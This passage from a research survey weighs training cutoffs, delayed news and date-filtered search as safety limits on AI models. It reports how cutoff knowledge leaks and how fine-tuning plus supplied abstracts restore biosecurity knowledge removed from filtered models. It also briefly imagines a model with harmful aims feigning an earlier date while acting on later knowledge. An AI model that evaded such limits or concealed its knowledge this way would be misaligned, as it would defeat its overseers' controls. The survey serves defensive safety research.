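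Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing an answer into TypewriterLM's training only if its words came from a text written before 1914, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program checked every answer and discarded those that broke the rule. The better of their two conversational models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model trained on answers that modern AI had written freely. This suggests that a developer can apply a cutoff to post-training without making a model much worse at following basic instructions, although both models followed them poorly.

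### What each extra year of text adds

A 1930 cutoff is far earlier than any a developer would choose as a safety measure. Finance researchers have built models with more realistic cutoffs to test trading strategies on past news, using models whose training data doesn't include what happened next.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, with yearly data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The later models therefore had newer text but not more of it, so the series is unusually useful for measuring the effect of recency.

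He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, covered a longer period with two series of much smaller models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT. They trained the first model in each series on text from before 2000, then updated it with one more year of text at a time, up to 2024. They tested both series on GLUE, a set of eight language tasks.

| Series | Cutoffs | Test | Earliest model | Latest model | Gain per year |
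|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 1999–2024 | GLUE | 84.71 | 85.54 | 0.03 |
| ChronoGPT | 1999–2024 | GLUE | 75.42 | 75.58 | 0.01 |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | Average of seven tests | 39.4 | 41.8 | 0.2 |

Twenty-five years of additional text improved ChronoBERT's average score by less than one point, but the effect varied by task. ChronoBERT gained more than four points at judging whether one sentence follows from another, while ChronoGPT lost more than five at recognizing grammatical sentences. The later models in these series were also trained on more text than the earlier ones, so newer text may not explain even the small average gains.

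GLUE scores, however, do not reflect pretraining alone, because He and colleagues fine-tuned every model on examples of each task before testing it. As with the two talkie coders, identical later training may have hidden differences from pretraining.

Newer training text raised the DatedGPT models' HellaSwag score from 47.4% for the 2013 model to 53.6% for the 2024 model, but the score for following precise instructions barely changed, from 34.9% to 35.3%. Yan and colleagues taught each model to follow instructions with material from its own year, and the 2013 material evidently worked about as well as the 2024 material did.

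Part of the HellaSwag gain may have come from the test's questions appearing on the web after its publication in 2019. This can't explain all of it, because among the versions without post-training, about half of the improvement had already happened by the 2018 model. The style of web writing may also have moved closer to the test's, which would fit what Luo and colleagues found with their rewritten scenes. The quality of the collected pages may have improved too.

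The models' results provide almost no evidence about advanced knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the 2013 model scored 23.1% and the 2024 model 23.7%, both slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four choices.

Researchers disagree about whether a cutoff has to make a model worse. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) accepts that a cutoff necessarily reduces performance compared with current alternatives. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, attribute most of the gap to the small size of earlier models with cutoffs. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens and concluded that developers have to give up "very little" performance to keep out future text.

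Their evidence supports part of that claim. Their largest 2024 model averaged 58.1% on seven tests of common-sense reasoning, compared with 48.9% for the 2024 ChronoGPT, a smaller model trained on less text. Meta's LLaMA-7B, which had no deliberate time limit, averaged 66.1%. But Meta released LLaMA-7B in 2023, so its training text was older than the 2024 model's. The eight-point difference must therefore come from size, data quality or training methods, not a lack of recent text. For the same reason, the comparison doesn't measure what happens when a developer moves the cutoff back by five or ten years. DatedGPT is better evidence on that, even though its models are smaller.

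Judging by the yearly models, a cutoff a few years in the past would probably reduce general ability only slightly. This makes the limit less of a burden on legitimate users, who would mostly lose recent facts, but it also makes the limit a poor way to reduce a model's overall ability.

### From small models to frontier systems

The experiments are more informative about basic abilities than about the advanced ones that make frontier systems dangerous. Models can learn grammar, simple arithmetic and everyday common sense from old text, and there is no obvious reason why larger models couldn't. But we can't learn how an early cutoff affects skilled hacking or long chains of research by testing a model that scores at chance on MMLU or fails 95% of software repairs.

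Models trained at larger scale may also benefit more from recent text. Even Qwen2.5, an older family of models that Hassid and colleagues used in their comparison, learned from 18 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many as talkie. A frontier model may learn something useful from a few hundred specialist articles that a small model would barely absorb. If so, tests on small models underestimate what is lost with an early cutoff, especially in fast-moving technical subjects. Olmedo's comparison could also underestimate this loss because the web twin learned from general web pages, whereas a company that wants a strong programming model can add far more code to its pretraining.

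A fairer test would split a large model's training at a past date, as Evans suggested, and give both copies the same post-training. It would need tasks that both copies can sometimes do. If the copy trained without the recent text caught up quickly, a pretraining cutoff would be a weak limit on skills. A lasting difference would mean that recent text provides something that later training cannot easily replace.

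A developer who tried this at full scale would have to decide how to date synthetic text. Evans proposed having a language model rewrite old documents to make up for their shortage, and *Physics of Language Models* recommends reasoning examples that may also be synthetic. A worked solution that an AI system wrote in 2026 may contain no fact from after 1990, yet it can teach a method of reasoning that hardly appears in older text. A rule based on when text was written would exclude this solution, but a rule based only on the events and discoveries the text mentions would allow it, and the model could then learn the newer method despite its old cutoff. Evans's answer was to train a weaker model on clean old text first and use that model to write the synthetic material.

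## Predicting events after the cutoff

Vintage models such as talkie keep many general language abilities, so an early cutoff mainly removes knowledge of later events. How much that matters depends on how quickly the world changes. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) called a model's ability to handle text from after its training period "temporal generalization". They found that language models predicted such text less well the later it was written. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

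### How much regular updating recovers

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect over more than a decade of web pages. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a crawl of the web from May 2013, then updated it with 113 later crawls, one at a time, up to July 2024. They tested versions of the model on text from before, around and after the date of the latest crawl each version was trained on.

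The table shows how much higher perplexity was on later text than on text from around the date of the latest crawl. The percentages come from the published results for the simplest method, which trained only on the newest crawl at each update. They account for text from some periods being harder to predict than text from others.

| Subject | Extra perplexity on later text |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a software library from 2016 | 19% |
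| Web pages in general | 17% |
| News pages | 11% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 10% |
| Wikipedia pages | 4% |
| Documentation for NumPy, a much older software library | −0.5% |
| Answers to mathematics questions | −2% |

For web pages in general, the later text was on average more than three years newer than the model. This average gap differs between subjects, so small differences in the table mean little. But the difference between PyTorch and mathematics is large, which suggests that an early cutoff does the most harm in young, fast-changing technical fields.

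Regular updating removed nearly all of this loss. On current web pages, the updated model did about as well as one trained from scratch on the whole period, but it forgot some of what it had learned from older pages unless Li and colleagues mixed old text into each update. With half old text and a gradually falling learning rate, updating roughly matched a series of models retrained every two years and used 2.6 times less computation. Old text helped with mathematics and NumPy but made the model worse on PyTorch and Stack Overflow.

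A year of monthly updates used about a third as many tokens as the initial training. An outsider could therefore undo a one-year cutoff in a small model with published weights at a modest cost.

### Five years of daily news

A model with higher perplexity may still answer questions correctly, so forecasting is a more practical test. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) used language models to write 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from daily news published between January 2020 and December 2024. One question was which streaming service would offer the film *The First Omen* by May 2024.

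Eight models answered without any outside information. Over the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions, where guessing gets 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing gets 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. These declines are about 0.23 and 0.11 percentage points a month.

The decline in accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-4, whose training cutoff was April 2023, answered 66.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly for 2022, 56.4% for 2023 and 51.6% for 2024. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of September 2021, fell only from 44.4% for 2022 to 43.1% for 2024. Two models from the company Mistral increasingly refused to answer the true-or-false questions. Dai and colleagues counted these refusals as errors, but accuracy still declined when they left them out.

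Accuracy fell much faster after the cutoff for some models but not for others, so the cutoff did not consistently act as a sharp limit on prediction. Dai and colleagues report the yearly rate of decline before and after the cutoff for five models on both kinds of question, and the decline was steeper after the cutoff in six of the ten cases.

One reason is that models already know less about the last months before their cutoff. All eight models, including those with much later cutoffs, got worse more quickly from around September 2021. Dai and colleagues suspect that training data contains more text from before that date, partly because many websites later blocked the crawlers that collect it. Li and colleagues found a related delay with Wikipedia, where their models were often best at predicting the names in a given month's articles only after training on web pages from years later. A model's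 effective cutoff for many subjects may therefore be well before the stated date.

### Three causes of the decline

The first cause is memorization, which makes questions about events before the cutoff too easy. A model asked in 2024 to "predict" an event of 2021 may have seen the outcome in its training data. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Hindcast* that such tests measure recall rather than foresight. Accuracy drops at the cutoff because the training data no longer contains the answers, but the model may be just as good at forecasting as before. GPT-4's 15-point drop between 2022 and 2024 therefore overstates how much forecasting skill a cutoff removes.

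Missing facts are the second cause. Dai and colleagues tested this by giving the models the article each question came from, which turned forecasting into reading comprehension. Most models then approached 90% accuracy, whereas their average scores for 2024 without the article ranged from 36% to 64%. Most errors on recent questions therefore came from missing information that the models could have used.

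Most models were still less accurate on newer events, even when given an article containing the answer. Dai and colleagues attribute this to a third cause, changed conditions, meaning that the models' picture of the world and of how people write about it was out of date. The decline may also have occurred because the models could combine the article with what they remembered for older events, but had only the article for newer ones. Dai and colleagues also switched to a newer model for writing the questions in late 2024, which may have changed how difficult they were. The remaining decline is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of changed conditions.

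The distinction matters for recency limits because retrieval can supply missing facts within seconds, but correcting out-of-date assumptions may take further training. Combining an early training cutoff with live search would leave only the third cause, which seems to be the smallest.

### Current systems with access to news

The models in that study are now old. Two ongoing contests measure how well current systems predict events that have not happened yet, so the systems cannot have memorized the outcomes.

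ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from public databases. It grades forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. By July 2026, the institute was reporting in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were about level with superforecasters.

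Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable each month, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

The ranking doesn't show how much these systems depend on recent news, because on market questions the entrants also receive the current market price. According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the results, 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

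Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, ran their system on ForecastBench's market questions with and without the price, and with and without the news, to separate the effects of the two.

| Information given to the model | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.116 |
| Market price | 0.103 |
| News search | 0.085 |
| Both | 0.075 |

Access to the market price alone closed about 42% of the gap between having no news and having a news search. The price without any model scored 0.096. An operator who delays an AI system's news but leaves it a live price feed would restore much of the predictive ability that the delay removed, because the price already reflects the news traders have seen. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that searches limited to past dates can leak later information, so the benefit of search may be slightly overstated.

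FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, compares AI bots with professional forecasters. The professionals beat the bots in the spring 2026 round, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*.

These bots seem to get most of the benefit of search with little effort. Metaculus says its own bots, which have ranked near the top, do one internet search and then combine five forecasts. In the spring round, it found that eleven bots built on DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same with different search setups. Winning bots did tend to use more sources, about 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the others, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. None of these comparisons varied the age of the news.

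Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*. They asked eight recent models 287 questions as if the date were July 1, 2026, with and without access to documents published before then. Retrieving these documents improved every model's overall score. Without retrieval, the squared error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 17% lower than that of a forecaster who always says 50%, and with retrieval it was 31% lower. On 54 questions that also had a market price, every model did worse than the market without retrieval, but six roughly matched it with retrieval.

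By this measure, GPT-6 Astra loses nearly half of its advantage over guessing without recent news. The rest comes from older knowledge and reasoning, which a recency limit does not affect.

News can also mislead a model. Retrieval corrected the models' average forecast on 41 questions but made it wrong on 11. In some cases, models trusted a specific but unofficial report, such as a launch date from social media, over a newer official statement. Retrieval was least useful for geopolitics, where much of the coverage is commentary and competing predictions. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) tested ten models on 150 prediction markets, at five points in each market's life. Web search improved every model's forecasts overall but made them worse in 12% of the combinations of model and time point. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) attributes similar failures to rumors and to giving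 the latest news too much weight.

### The cost of a delay

In the ideal experiment, the same model would answer the same questions on the same day, with news that ends a day, a week or a month earlier. Several experiments come close, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done exactly this, so there is no reliable figure for how much accuracy a model loses per week or month of delay.

Dai and colleagues let models retrieve five news articles per question, but none from after a chosen date. Accuracy dropped noticeably for events just after each chosen date. When the articles were older than a model's own training cutoff, the model sometimes did worse than it did from memory, as Llama 3 8B did. They wanted to relate the effect of the retrieval limit to that of the training cutoff, but the trend was too weak over the period they covered.

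*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a frozen search index. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an archive of about 7 million news articles and 330 questions about events between January 1 and March 28, 2026. The questions had no answer choices, so the model had to think of possible outcomes itself. The experiment started on December 24 and moved forward one day at a time. In the normal version, each day's news was added to the archive and the model could revise its forecasts. In the other version, no articles were added after the start.

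By the end, GPT-5.5's most likely answer was right for 24.8% of the questions with daily news and 17.9% with the frozen archive. If the events were spread evenly over the period, the frozen news was about seven weeks old on average when a question was settled, so the loss of 6.9 percentage points would be roughly one point per week.

That is only a rough estimate from one model, and the loss may not build up steadily. The frozen archive also got older every day, whereas a rolling delay would keep the news at a constant age. And the model did better than it had with daily news, getting 31.2% right, when Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was known. This was apparently because it had not revised its earlier forecasts enough in the daily-news version. Even so, GPT-5.5 kept nearly three-quarters of its normal accuracy with news up to three months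 old.

Old news can still improve forecasts. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models only articles published at least a month before each question was settled. This improved accuracy by 9% to 18% compared with no articles. They did not test fresher news alongside it, so the result does not show how much of the benefit a one-month delay removes.

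Other experiments moved the forecast date and the news cutoff forward together. In *WorldReasoner* (2026), three models with search were right about 62% to 65% of the time early in a question's forecasting period and 77% to 80% of the time one day before it ended. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12 models' forecasts through 230 events, using a version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers. Lower scores are better, and giving every answer equal probability scored 0.771. With search, the average score was 0.670 during the opening third of an event and 0.606 during the final third. Without search, it stayed near 0.769 throughout, barely better than guessing, so knowing that the date was later evidently helped little without the news.

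The improvement varied widely with the amount of new evidence that appeared between forecasts. Ye and colleagues found that the score improved by 0.007 in the quarter of intervals with the least new evidence and by 0.071, about ten times as much, in the quarter with the most. The loss from a particular week's delay could therefore be far from the average. A month's delay might hardly matter while a court case is waiting for its hearing, but a one-day delay could matter a great deal if the judge rules that day.

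Short delays probably reduce the accuracy of forecasts most just before an event is settled. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that some models beat the prediction market when the outcome was still far off, but that the market overtook them close to the end because it reacted faster to breaking news. Those models had no deliberate delay. Adding one would put them further behind in the final hours but would affect their longer-range forecasts much less.

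## Tests of whether a recency limit holds

These estimates of what is lost through a delay assume that the system lacked the later information. If later information leaks in, a forecasting test overstates a model's ability, and a safety limit gives less protection than its operator expects. Researchers have looked for leaks in training data, instructions and search tools. Most wanted fair forecasting tests, so few deliberately tried to break a limit, as an attacker would.

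### Measuring an effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, estimated effective cutoffs by finding which version of a changing text a model knows best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Text that resembles the training data surprises a model less. If $\mathrm{PPL}_r(m)$ is the average perplexity on source $r$ as it stood in month $m$, the effective cutoff for that source is

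$$T_r = \arg\min_m \mathrm{PPL}_r(m),$$

which is the month with the lowest perplexity.

For models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, that month was March 2020, the date of the collection's Wikipedia copy. Another model, RedPajama, had a March 2023 copy in its training data but best matched the Wikipedia of mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages in its data were older versions that came from general web crawls and that the deduplication software missed. The Pile included its Wikipedia copy three times, so that copy outweighed the old versions from web crawls.

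Old copies also help explain why the effective cutoff differs by subject. An encyclopedia entry exists in many versions, and the older ones have had longer to spread across the web, while a news article usually has only one version. When Cheng and colleagues tested models on *New York Times* articles, perplexity rose for articles from early 2020, when the models' web data ended.

A safety audit needs the date of the latest information in a model, whereas $T_r$ marks the version that best matches the model's knowledge. RedPajama's training data included text from 2023, even though its knowledge of Wikipedia resembled the 2019 version. An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one suggests that answers may be outdated, but it doesn't show that the model lacks newer facts.

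LLMLagBench, the test by Pęzik and colleagues, comes closer to what an audit needs. They asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven per week. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked | Measured drops |
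|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

Asking a model for its own cutoff is a poor test. gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, gave a date almost three years earlier than the one OpenAI gives. Several models' average scores also dropped twice. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at the first drop and to 0.05 at the second, perhaps because different phases of training used text from different periods.

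GPT-3.5 Turbo is the table's most worrying case for a recency limit. Its second drop came seven months after the stated cutoff, which suggests it had partial knowledge of the months in between.

Refusals make the results harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, but a model can decline to discuss events it knows about. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a possible example. GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, normally replied that it knew of no meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November 2023, it correctly placed the meeting in San Francisco on November 15. It may have guessed the date, since in October the press had already discussed a November visit.

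Paleka and colleagues warn that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, and that data on users' preferences collected later adds a little newer information. They recommend allowing a margin of a few months. The release date is the only firm upper limit, and it holds only if nobody changes the weights or adds news to the instructions afterward.

Outsiders have trouble settling doubtful cases. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research in which methods for detecting whether a document was in a model's training data barely beat chance on models trained on the Pile. In Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), Marone says his team could check its cutoff estimates for Olmo, an open model, against the published training data, but could not verify its estimates for closed models. A government that imposed a training cutoff would probably have to inspect the training data.

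### How later facts got into vintage models

The builders of vintage models try harder than anyone to keep later text out, but they haven't fully succeeded. A version of talkie, whose training text was supposed to end in 1930, was asked who was president of the United States in 1936. It named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his laws, with some wrong dates. The 13-billion-parameter model could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

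Levine and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. A modern document may have the wrong date in a library's records, or an old book may contain an introduction or footnotes that an editor added decades later. Their filter removed documents containing anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some. Luo and colleagues found another cause in TypewriterLM. Their largest source was filtered by a single main date for each title, so later volumes of a journal that began before 1913 could pass the filter.

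Leaks of this kind probably reveal famous facts more often than obscure ones. Almost any book from the 1950s contains signs that there was a second world war, so a few misdated books can reveal it. A software flaw that appears in one technical notice is much less likely to leak by accident. Accidental leaks may therefore matter less for cyberattack than for situational awareness, where a few leaked facts could let a model infer that the present is later than its cutoff.

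### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A cheaper approach is to leave a model as it is and instruct it to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested this with three kinds of question:

- Direct facts, such as who is president. With a cutoff in 2022, the right answer is Joe Biden.
- Word meanings. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock.
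- Facts that a later event changed. With a cutoff in 2018, a model should predict that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because it should not know about the pandemic that delayed them to 2021.

The instruction worked for about 82.5% of the direct facts and 70% of the word meanings, averaged over three models, but for only 19.2% of the causally linked facts. The question in the Olympics example does not mention the pandemic, so the model has to detect that its usual answer depends on information the instruction rules out.

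Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the causally linked questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with 14% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve on this by adding two short steps before the answer. The model first restates its cutoff, then recalls a relevant fact from before that date. The table gives success rates with the instruction alone and with both steps added. For the causally linked questions, it counts only answers that are right for the earlier date.

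| Model | Direct facts, instruction alone | Direct facts, with recall | Linked facts, instruction alone | Linked facts, with recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 80.3% | 39.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 74.3% | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% | 78.8% | 61.6% | 70.2% |

The recall steps clearly help with linked facts, but the models still fail on 30% to 41% of them. Asking a model to think step by step, a common way to improve answers, can lower its score. It cut GPT-4o's score on linked facts from 50.5% to 25.1%, possibly because a longer explanation includes more of the events the model is supposed to ignore. The score for gpt-oss-120b, which is trained to reason, hardly changed.

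These percentages depend heavily on the choice of questions. With the same instruction and the original, looser measure, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the linked facts in Gao and colleagues' test but 57% in this one. Its score on direct facts was lower in this test, at 65% compared with 86%. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

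A cutoff is slightly easier to maintain when it falls well before the event in question. Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with a cutoff that should have made the answer no. The plain instruction worked 67% of the time when the cutoff was in the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. With both recall steps, the success rate averaged about 90%.

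The same weakness appears with economic data. *Reading or Remembering?* cites a study by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which models recalled past economic figures even when told to respect a historical cutoff. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because models cannot reliably identify which of their knowledge predates the cutoff. The paper proposes software that checks the date of each claim in a draft and has the model rewrite the answer without the claims that fail the check. This could catch a forbidden fact in the draft, but the model would still contain the fact.

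In all these tests the model was trying to obey the cutoff. Telling a model to observe a cutoff leaves the later information in its weights, so a user who can override the instruction may be able to retrieve that information. A model with harmful aims could also answer as if it were 2020 while using information about 2026 to choose its actions.

### Search engines with a date filter

The easiest way to do lagged retrieval is to restrict a live search engine to older pages. Paleka and colleagues found that this lets in later information, partly because some pages have the wrong date. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to January through September 2024, returned a page dated January that highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

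The ranking of search results can also reveal the future, even when every page predates the limit. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned results about American politics, an association that became strong only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute. This happens because today's search engine ranks old pages in a way that reflects what later became important. The leak is much weaker than a page that contains the answer, but filtering the pages cannot remove it.

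*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* measured how often the first kind of leak occurs. The researchers retrieved about 100 pages for each of 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes, using Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters to exclude anything published after the question opened. An AI model then judged how much information from after that date each page contained.

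| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with some later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

Many of the leaks came from pages that had changed since publication. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 was unchanged, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the date on the page would not have caught the leak. A page can also leak information by leaving an event out. One timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a reader could work out that none had happened by 2024.

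The leaks made forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions for which at least one page gave the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.244 without search and 0.242 with only the clean pages, both barely better than always guessing 50%. With the pages containing major leaks, it scored 0.108. These questions were chosen as the worst cases, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller. The same model scored the pages for leaks and made the forecasts, although its leak scores matched those of human reviewers 76% of the time.

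In the earlier formula, $q$ is the chance that a system finds withheld information anyway. For these questions, Google's filter has a $q$ of about 0.41 when the system reads 100 pages. An agent that reads only a few pages would find less. Newer cutoffs also leaked less, because the pages had less time to change. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information for questions from 2021, and 27% for questions from 2025. A safety delay of a few weeks might leak even less, but the audit didn't test delays that short.

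An alternative is to use an archive of pages saved before the chosen date. A saved copy cannot acquire new text, so the relevant date is when the page was saved, not the date printed on it. The same applies to databases, because their old entries can be revised. Paleka and colleagues mention that Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer show the original figures. Filtering such a database for 2001 would return the figures as revised in 2002.

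Archives still need a way to rank pages. A system by FutureSearch uses live Google rankings and then returns only pages it saved before the cutoff, so the rankings can still leak later information. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple word matching or older ranking models, though these give worse results. An operator who wants a rolling delay has an easier task than a researcher reconstructing the web of 2021, because the operator can save pages and ranking software today and release both to the AI system later. The search audit recommends frozen archives but did not test one.

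### Can someone put the knowledge back?

A limit on training data also has to survive later changes to the model, especially if its developer publishes the weights. The best evidence on this comes from models trained without text on a particular topic, rather than without text from a particular period. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of warning words, or 8% to 9% of all documents.

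The filtered models scored near chance on questions about the topic when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. On other subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the missing material, using about 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. According to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, performance could improve but stayed well below that of the unfiltered model. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

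The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. In the revised paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) accept that 300 million tokens is not large in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect the main difficulty to be the shortage of good training material. The test questions and specialist documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

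Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found less resistance in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. Bringing it to the level of an unfiltered model took 85 to 92 million tokens of fine-tuning. That was still about seven times the 13 million needed for a model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard "unlearning" method. In both studies, it was harder to teach a model knowledge it had never acquired than to restore knowledge that someone had tried to suppress.

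Putting the information in the prompt requires no training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking, an extra safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing when the forbidden topic comes up, prevented this. But all the defenses failed when the attackers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

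That weakness can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights and give only trusted users a version that can access a database of that knowledge. Under a recency limit, a similar database could give defenders separate, faster access to new security warnings.

### From withholding a topic to withholding a period

The result for prompts should carry over fully. Dai and colleagues' models also did much better when the prompt included the article each forecasting question was based on.

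Resistance to fine-tuning probably carries over less well to a recency limit. O'Brien and colleagues rely on the dangerous text being scarce, whereas last year's news is abundant and easy to get. An attacker would need a great deal of text to restore everything a model missed in a year, but may want only a narrow part, such as recent security notices. Olmedo's 1930 model learned some software repair from a similarly narrow set of transcripts.

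Mistakes in sorting documents are a problem for both content filtering and training cutoffs. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep it from learning Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when even a few Spanish stories slipped through. Misdated pages could weaken a training cutoff in the same way. When uncertain, O'Brien and colleagues removed too much rather than too little. A developer could likewise drop every document without a reliable date, but this would exclude far more than 9% of the web if reliable dates are rare.

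Shilov and colleagues propose confining what a model learns from labeled documents to a separate part of the network, then deleting that part after training. Unlabeled documents on the same topic also tended to affect mainly that part, so the method tolerated labeling errors better than filtering did. It slowed training on general knowledge by 6%. It is unclear whether the method would work for a time period, because documents from one year have much less in common than documents in one language.

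O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If so, an early cutoff could keep a model from knowing about a particular flaw or event, but might not stop it from suspecting that it is being tested.

### Which limits hold best

Leaving text out of pretraining has the strongest evidence behind it. It is the only one of these limits that researchers have attacked on a large scale, and the missing knowledge stayed hard to restore. However, the attack was on a topic filter, and vintage models show that filtering by date lets more of the excluded information through. Companies already filter by topic. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, reports that OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity text from the pretraining data of its open-weights model.

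An archive of saved pages ranks second, mostly because its pages don't change, and page changes cause most of the clear leaks in date-filtered search. The evidence for using an archive is still indirect.

Instructed cutoffs rank third. They work most of the time on direct questions, which may be good enough for a history lesson or a rough forecasting test, but not for keeping a dangerous fact from someone who wants it. Date filters on live search rank last because, for most questions, they let through major information from after the cutoff even when nobody is trying to get around them. Against a determined user, date filters might work better than instructed cutoffs, because the user still has to find a page with the later information, whereas a model under an instructed cutoff already contains it.

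## Cybersecurity: results before and after the training cutoff

Leaving text out of pretraining seems to be the most reliable limit, but we still need to know whether it makes an attacker weaker. Cybersecurity allows a fairly direct test because public disclosures of software flaws are dated. Researchers can test the same agent on flaws disclosed before its training cutoff and on flaws disclosed after it. If the agent does much better on the older ones, it was probably relying on disclosures it remembered from training, and an earlier cutoff would remove more of them. If it does about equally well on both, those memories matter little for the task.

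### Success rates on older and newer flaws

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this kind, built from 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws became public between January 2017 and April 2025. An agent receives the vulnerable program's source code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the program. The attempt counts only if the same input does not crash the repaired version.

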